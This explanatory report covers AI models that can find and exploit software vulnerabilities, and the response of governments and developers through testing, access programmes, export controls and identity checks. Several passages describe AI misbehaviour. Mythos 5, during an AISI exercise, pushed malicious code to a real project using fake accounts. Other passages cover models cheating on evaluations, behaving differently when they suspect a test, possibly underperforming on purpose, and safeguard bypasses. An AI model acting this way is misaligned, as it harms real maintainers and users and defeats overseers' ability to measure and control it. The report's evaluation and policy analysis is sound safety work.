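# How governments respond to AI systems that can hack: testing, access, export controls and national cybersecurity strategies

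## What AI systems can now do in hacking

Since the spring of 2026, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have been able to do much of the work of a skilled hacker. They can search a widely used program's code, find a flaw its makers overlooked, and write another program that uses the flaw to break in. On April 7, 2026, the American company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had done this with every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept it off the market and gave it to about fifty organisations that build or protect important software. Over the following months, governments tested and negotiated for access to such models, put two of them under export control for less than three weeks, rewrote national cybersecurity strategies, and pressed for software flaws to be fixed faster.

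### One flaw, from discovery to repair

OpenBSD, a free operating system with a reputation for strict security, contained a vulnerability for 27 years. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not want. Organisations run OpenBSD on firewalls and other equipment that guards networks. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets a computer receiving data over the internet report which pieces are missing, so that the sender can resend only those. The new code did not fully check the numbers in these reports, so anyone could crash the machine remotely by sending a suitably malformed one.

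Mythos Preview found the old OpenBSD flaw during Anthropic's own tests. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure. The testers put the software and its source code in a sealed environment without internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the software to check for them and wrote a report. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy filtered the reports for flaws that were real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

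Until OpenBSD's developers fixed it, the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know of or has not yet fixed. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, in this case a program that sends the malformed report. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. OpenBSD (2026) published its three-line patch with one sentence of explanation on March 25, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement.

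Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology site heise, doubts that the flaw deserved its headlines. The crash had probably never happened in practice, anyone who used the system's automatic patching tool was safe before the flaw became public, and a crash interrupts a service without giving the attacker any data. These are fair points about this flaw, but they do not apply to what the model found in FreeBSD, a related operating system. Using the same procedure, it discovered a 17-year-old vulnerability and, after several hours with no human help beyond the first request, produced a working exploit that let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running a common file-sharing service.

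Anthropic's larger claim, of thousands of serious vulnerabilities, was harder for outsiders to check in April. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them, so the company could describe only a few. The model assigned the severity ratings. Human reviewers had checked 198 of the reports by then and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them.

### Why the same ability serves attack and defence

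The search works the same way whether the user is a defender who will patch the flaws it finds or an attacker who will exploit them. Carlini and colleagues add that Mythos Preview's hacking ability arose from general progress in programming, reasoning and working without supervision, and that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack. The same progress made it better at repairing code. A company that wants to sell a very good programming model therefore cannot easily avoid giving it the ability to hack.

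Even writing exploits has a defensive use. A software maker with hundreds of bug reports must decide which to fix first, and a working exploit is better evidence of a flaw's severity than an opinion. Engineers who read the faulty FreeBSD code, for example, might have concluded that a standard protection made the flaw harmless, but the exploit showed that the protection did not apply there.

Since both attackers and defenders can use the tool, it matters who gets it first. A head start lets defenders find flaws and distribute patches before attackers can search for the same flaws, but if attackers get the tool first, they can collect zero-days that nobody else is looking for. Attackers can also study a released patch to locate the flaw it fixes, then attack machines before their owners install it. Carlini and colleagues tested whether Mythos Preview could exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel,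 the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. From a list of 100 flaws, the model picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them.

The time available for patching has been shrinking in any case. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank paper from spring 2026, reports that the average time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. These averages cover only vulnerabilities that someone exploited, historically 5 to 6% of those discovered, according to *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis in Just Security, an online journal of national security law. The newest average may also be too low because recently disclosed vulnerabilities have had little time to be exploited late. The trend is believable, but the 20-hour figure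 should not be read as the time available to patch a typical vulnerability.

Researchers disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the long run. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead eventually, as they did with fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until something breaks. People once feared that fuzzers would arm attackers, but they are now a routine part of securing software. The comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer only finds the crash and a person must write the exploit, whereas Mythos Preview can do both. IAPS is more worried, arguing that attackers have stronger incentives to automate and fewer obstacles, while a hospital or a water utility often cannot switch off its systems to install a patch. The disagreement is about how quickly defenders can repair their systems. A few months' head start helps the maker of a browser that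 updates itself much more than it helps a plant whose operators install patches once a quarter.

The head start will probably not last either. IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones and would reach the level of Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. It extrapolated from general ability, so the estimate is only a rough guide to hacking ability. Just Security similarly argued that restricting one model helps only temporarily, because other American companies were likely to develop similar abilities and Chinese companies had repeatedly caught up within months.

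### The models from March to December 2026

Hackers were using AI before Mythos. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations. According to IAPS, the model did 80 to 90% of the work, though the group's tools were unsophisticated and only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a February 2026 case in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to get into devices whose owners had weak passwords and no second login step. Stolen passwords were enough, so the attacker did not need a new vulnerability.

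Finding unknown flaws in large numbers was a newer skill. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month, found more than 500 of them in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. It was poor at turning flaws into working exploits. In Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview later produced 181. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's chief worry is that Mythos Preview could turn single flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join them into a complete one.

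The public first learned of Mythos Preview by accident on March 26, 2026, when drafts of blog posts that Anthropic had left in a public database revealed its name. Anthropic officially announced the model on April 7, together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to it for defensive work. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic ruled out a general release of the model but said it hoped to sell others of the same class later, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. The company was already in talks with US officials about what the model could do in attack and in defence.

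OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, followed with GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, models for security work. Trusted Access for Cyber, its counterpart to Glasswing, is a programme for vetted defenders.

On June 9, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted the public release with the company's position in April, when it considered no existing safeguard sufficient. Three days after the release, a US export control order led Anthropic to withdraw both models from all customers. General access returned on July 1.

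Version 5.1 of both models came out on September 1, and version 5.2, still current in December 2026, on November 9. The price fell from $25 per million input tokens (the small units in which models process text) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 and $40 for the new pair, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a company test. Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off found 81.3%. Carlini and colleagues had warned in April that models can do well on such tests partly by remembering published flaws. Still, the narrow gap suggests that by November the restricted series was no longer the only one able to find flaws.

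### How Fable differs from Mythos

Fable and Mythos are the same model, sold with different safeguards and access rules. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable for danger. When a classifier detects a request for help with a cyberattack, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, and at launch they also flagged harmless requests, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards and limited access to users it had selected.

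The line between the two has moved since June. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a security specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission, but in early use it blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor. The restriction on exploits matches what worried Anthropic most about Mythos Preview. It also prevents defenders outside the vetted group from using the public version to write a working exploit, which would prove that a flaw is serious.

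Anthropic reserves direct access to Mythos 5.2, where the user decides what the model does, for approved organisations. But Pogorelec notes that any business customer on the company's Enterprise plan can use the model through Claude Security, a product that scans the customer's code and tracks repairs.

Only the classifiers separate a product on general sale from a restricted hacking tool. Anyone who gets past them can use the same model that vetted defenders use. The June 12 order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found such a bypass, according to Anthropic.

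### The government bodies and what they want

Intelligence agencies have the most divided interest. The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and also protects the systems that handle American national security information. A zero-day is useful for spying until someone repairs it, but protecting systems requires repairing it as soon as possible. A model that finds zero-days helps with both tasks, so an agency has reason to want it early and to want rivals not to have it. States have long discovered or bought such flaws. IAPS describes a Chinese system that channels newly found vulnerabilities to the state, which either reports them to the software's makers or keeps them for attacks. With enough computing power, a state could use a model to search a particular target's software on demand, without keeping a stockpile. But a secret flaw is less useful once many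 others can find it with the same kind of model.

Civilian cyber agencies, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the European Union's ENISA and South Korea's KISA, want vulnerabilities fixed. CISA keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, and scans organisations' systems for unpatched machines they might otherwise miss. These agencies want the operators of power grids and hospitals to have access to the models, and they want warning before large numbers of new vulnerability reports arrive.

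AI testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), need access to the model itself, preferably before its release and without its safeguards, because tests with safeguards on measure the safeguards as much as the model's hacking ability. The institutes' work matters because most of what anyone knew about Mythos Preview in April came from its developer, and IAPS criticised this dependence.

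Within hours of the April 7 announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank executives together to warn them about the model. Finance ministries are more concerned with banks and payment systems than with the model itself, and they want them to search their own software for flaws before attackers do.

Anthropic, rather than any of these bodies, trained Mythos Preview, tested it first and chose who received it, and most of the chosen organisations were American. Just Security reported that European allies were asking why a private American company should make decisions that so strongly affected their security, while the Trump administration was reportedly resisting a plan to admit 70 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) records that the company admitted about 150 on June 2, after several weeks of work with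 the US government and others. OpenAI, which ran the other programme of this kind, is also American, so a foreign ministry or bank that wanted to check its software with the best tool available had to ask a private company in the United States.

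## How governments test a model's hacking ability

Most public evidence on how well frontier models hack comes from their developers and from one government body, Britain's AISI, which has tracked this ability since 2023. The NSA tests models on a classified benchmark, and Japan plans its own evaluations.

### How an institute gets the model

Anyone can test an open-weight model, because its developer has published the parameters needed to run it. To test other models, an institute needs the developer's cooperation. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it also has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In its first year, AISI focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best then available.

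Under these arrangements AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release, so the British government did not have to depend on Anthropic's account. But the developer decides which version the testers receive. AISI first tested an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before development had finished, and later received a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, identifies the stronger one as the version Project Glasswing partners used from April 7. AISI's first published results therefore understated the capabilities of the model those partners were using.

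### From single puzzles to whole networks

The simpler kind of test is a capture-the-flag challenge. The testers hide a piece of data, the flag, in a target system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. AISI sorts these challenges into four difficulty levels, runs each several times and reports the average success rate.

Each challenge tests a narrow skill, but a real attack combines many such skills. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines on which a model must plan and carry out an attack without help. In a range called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a small company's network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It counts the steps completed in each attempt to give partial credit, and separately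 counts the attempts that reach the end.

The score also depends on how long the testers let the model work. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

Completing The Last Ones shows that a model can take over a small, badly defended network once someone has let it in. The range had no security staff to stop the intruder and lacked defensive tools that companies often have. The model also faced no penalty for setting off alarms, which may end an attack on a real network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore leaves open whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

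### Mythos Preview in April

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment. The later checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

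The rise from 3 successes to 6 could be partly luck, because with only ten attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). The newer version also completed a range that the earlier one had failed, which is better evidence that the model had improved.

A few weeks after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview as exceptionally dangerous, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. On the government's expert challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%.

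### The autumn models and a harder range

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence. The range imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Testers had planted a route through each of the earlier ranges for models to find. AISI planted none in Zero Energy, followed standard defensive practices and had experts review the design.

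AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models solved the test in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news site's account of the test, reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks more time or different prompting might have helped. The widely quoted figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. Its median cost per success was about $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

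In AISI's ranges, these two models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do before. Earlier models had applied known techniques.

The conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. Automated security controls were running, but nobody was watching the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords but started in roughly the position of an intruder already inside the network, so the result is much stronger evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search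 but also fewer ways in.

OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own safety framework. Under the framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI considers its result to support the rating under the second criterion.

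Irregular, an outside evaluator that tested the older of the two models, reached a more cautious conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Evidently the two testers mean different things by "hardened". In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (100% against 85%) but about the same at evading detection (52% against 51%). Zero Energy could not detect this pattern, because evasion matters little on a network without a security team.

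Without waiting for a test with defenders, the NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also estimates how fast models' hacking ability is improving, using a measure called a time horizon. It assigns each of its narrow hacking tasks the time a human expert would need, then uses a model's successes and failures to calculate the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon today is *h* and the doubling time is *d* months, the curve gives a horizon of *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months.

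In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. This raises the growth in a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a steeper trend.

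The estimate does not depend heavily on any one model. When each model is left out in turn, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other estimates are similar. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a software task AI can complete, imply about 4.2 months for programming. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, which tested hacking tasks with ten security professionals and used a 50% success rate.

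The tasks used to measure time horizons are a weaker point. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of them and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite can no longer place an upper limit on such a model's time horizon. AISI also caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on its ranges, because without the cap the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The cap keeps old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do. A horizon measured on self-contained exercises also does not measure how many attacks would succeed against companies that defend themselves.

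### Was Mythos really a jump?

Some security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. In June, Epoch AI published a review of the public evidence that distinguished between finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it, two abilities that the argument had conflated.

For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some of the earlier scepticism arose because people had compared GPT-5.5 with the weaker checkpoint, or had used benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum. The index partly overlaps with the results above because it includes AISI's challenges and ranges, and some of its other scores come from Anthropic and OpenAI. But the jump also appears on newer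 tests such as ExploitBench, in which models try to exploit known flaws in the program that runs web pages' code in Chrome.

Progress in finding flaws is harder to judge than progress in exploiting them. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious published vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. This could reflect a much better model, but it could also reflect more spending, because Anthropic had offered Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. Epoch AI therefore accepts that the ability to exploit flaws jumped, but considers the gain in finding them unresolved.

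Two objections support its caution. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic chose to publicise. This weakens the claim that only Mythos could detect them, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. The second objection concerns curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose developers had already checked its code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems better than the earlier tools had.

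Curl is among the most thoroughly examined programs in the world, so finding few flaws in it does not mean the model will find few in other software. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI suggests that the model's main practical advantage in finding flaws is fewer false alarms and more accurate judgements of severity, because it can check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. This could help an organisation with few engineers as much as finding more bugs would.

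### When a model recognises the test

All these results are reliable only if a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If a model reaches the flag by a shortcut its testers did not intend, its score overstates its hacking skill.

Later that month AISI discovered a more serious problem. It had given Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network, with safeguards turned off and internet access allowed, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026)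 found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume, with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how AISI designs the exercises. Running a test without internet access, as in the Zero Energy runs, makes it safer but less like a real attack.

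When AISI's researchers recreated the July incident in simulation, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that it often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A belief that the targets were simulated is therefore a poor excuse for the behaviour, and they advise evaluators to count such actions as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

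The opposite distortion is that a model behaves better because it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as intended. The model did not necessarily act on this suspicion. Anthropic's audit looked for signs inside the model that test awareness had influenced a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did not estimate how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

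*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that placed Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Adding one sentence stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same sentence made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result covers a single environment and peralice calls it very tentative, but it illustrates why a good score from a newer model is harder to interpret. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better in the recreated July incident because of improved training or because they recognised an evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

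These findings concern how models behave, but hacking scores face a similar danger: a model may deliberately do less than it can and so appear harmless. Removing every clue that a model is being tested is difficult. In April an AI agent that AISI had confined to a test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. Successes are less vulnerable to this problem than failures. If GPT-6.2 Astra takes over a network 12 times out of 12 without cheating, it has the ability, whatever it believed about the exercise. A model that fails may lack the ability, may have run out of tokens or may have held back.

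### The claim about classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Intelligence Committee, has said that Mythos broke into almost all classified systems within hours, a far more alarming account than any of AISI's. His is a politician's description, without the runs, scores and stated limits of a published evaluation. The speed is believable, since the best Zero Energy run in AISI's tests took little more than five hours. But AISI used simulated networks, so its results can neither confirm nor refute the rest of Warner's account.

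How alarming the account is depends on how the test was set up. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so breaking in from outside would be much harder than a test in which the model started inside, which would resemble AISI's ranges. It also matters whether the testers used live systems or copies, whether defenders were trying to stop the model, and whether "broke into" means controlling a whole system or finding one usable flaw. Without those facts, it is unclear what "almost all" is a share of, and the claim is weak evidence of how Mythos would perform against a defended network.

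### How institutes share their findings

CAISI, the American institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests models under voluntary agreements. In late 2024, under its former name, the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart jointly evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A 2024 agreement between the two institutes provides for joint tests, shared access to models and staff exchanges.

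In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares how well Kimi K3 and other models write exploits on ExploitBench. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability.

The gap between open-weight models and the leading closed models matters to every government that hopes to benefit from restricted access, because nobody can recall an open-weight model or stop its users from removing the safeguards. In July, AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The estimate spans several months because the two kinds of test gave different results. One open model matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on narrow tasks, but matched only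 Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on the cyber ranges.

By the end of 2026, an open-weight model had caught up with the Mythos series as it stood in June. Moonshot AI published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the month by which IAPS had expected Chinese models to reach the level of Mythos Preview. On December 8, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

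AISI has also built links with countries that have less direct access to the leading developers. It announced a partnership with Canada's AI safety institute in 2024, and the two countries agreed another in October 2026. Its May agreement with the Australian institute covers testing methods and the exchange of research findings. In July, an international network of such institutes met in Seoul to work on common methods. Through these exchanges, a government can learn what a restricted model can do without negotiating with its developer.

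## How companies decide who may use restricted models

Power companies and banks need the developer's permission to use a restricted model. Their government cannot give them access, even if it knows what the model can do. In the spring of 2026, the two main developers took opposite approaches to granting access. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself, starting with some of the largest technology companies. OpenAI let anyone apply to Trusted Access for Cyber and verified applicants' identities.

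### What Glasswing members received and owed

Eleven companies and non-profits joined Anthropic as launch partners on April 7, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others, which it described only as organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. In its announcement, it invited only maintainers of open-source software to apply.

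Anthropic explained its choices better when it enlarged the programme in June. It wrote that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most members, but did not explain how it reached that figure. New members also had to meet security requirements before they could use the model. Choosing members by the potential harm of an attack favours suppliers of widely used software over a single hospital or water utility. That makes sense if the aim is to repair the most widely used code first, but the hospital then depends on its suppliers to find the flaws and on its own staff to install the patches.

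Members could use the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They spent the $100 million in credits before paying. Anthropic expected them to search their own code and open-source code, examine finished programs without seeing their source code, and run penetration tests.

In return, the partners publicly committed to little. They were to share information and best practices with one another as far as they were able, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. The announcement set no deadline for repairing flaws and did not require anyone to report them to a government. For the timing of disclosure, Anthropic pointed to the software industry's long-standing convention of making a vulnerability public 90 days after its discovery.

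Confidentiality agreements initially limited what members could tell outsiders. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the members had asked for these agreements and that Anthropic later loosened them to let members share their findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public. At about the same time, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others of urgent cyber risks. He had a point, because banks run much of the same software and a secrecy clause is a poor fit for a programme meant to protect it.

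Anthropic can see a good deal of what members do. Since June 9 it has required prompts to Mythos-class models, and the models' answers, to be kept for 30 days, even for customers who normally have a no-storage agreement. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), some kinds of misuse are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt hoping one gets past the safeguards. Employees cannot read the conversations by default. A small group of reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, for example after an automated system has flagged the content, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Some organisations are exempt from the storage rule. For the rest, the stored requests may well include descriptions of unfixed flaws, which a foreign government would be uncomfortable leaving with an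 American company.

### The White House objects

In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, and the Trump administration told the company that it disagreed. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, and an administration official who asked not to be named then confirmed it to Bloomberg (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, April 30).

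The reason for the opposition is less certain than the opposition itself, because only the Journal's unnamed sources gave one. They said officials feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without hampering the government's own use of Mythos. Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg, but Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes a spokesperson's denial: "Compute is not a constraint". The spokesperson added that talks with the government about bringing in more organisations were continuing.

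Neither report mentions a legal order, but the company had strong reasons to listen even without an explicit threat. Earlier in the year, after talks on military use of its models broke down, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. The two were in court. The White House had considered an executive order to remove the company's products from government systems, but by the end of April it was considering a different order that might settle the dispute. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that regulating by contract gives enormous power to whichever agency negotiates the contract. She was talking about the Pentagon dispute, and there is no public evidence that officials linked that dispute to the Glasswing list.

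The White House's objection delayed the expansion at most. On June 2 Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, roughly twice the number the White House had opposed adding five weeks earlier, bringing the total to about 200. They were based in more than 15 countries and included operators of power, water, health and communications services. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check the selection against the company's stated test. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries, which came from a person familiar with the matter. All 14 are friendly to the United States, including Germany, France, India and South Korea.

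It is not publicly known whether officials changed any names on the list, but their part in the selection became more regular. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described Glasswing's further growth as a collaboration with US government partners. Since October, the company and the government have together reviewed every new applicant for Anthropic's highest level of access. Anthropic has published no rule on what happens if the two disagree.

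### Identity checks at OpenAI

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone who means to patch them or someone who means to exploit a system. Knowing who is asking helps tell the two apart. Individuals verified themselves with a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026). Teams that wanted more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

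A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added tiers, with GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest. In May it showed how the levels differed, using a known flaw in a widely used web programming tool. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit. For a verified defender, the same model wrote one and tried it on a practice server, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, also built the live attack. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

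Companies restrict what a model will do through filters, like Fable's classifiers, and through refusals learned in training. OpenAI can loosen the filters for a verified user at once, but it has to train another model to remove the refusals. Its figures from August suggest that training another model makes much more difference. On a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login, GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5% of the time for ordinary users and 2.0% for users verified at the lower tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, reserved for the upper tier, complied 95.0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). A user mistakenly approved at the lower tier therefore gained much less help with such requests than one mistakenly approved at the upper tier, at least with these models.

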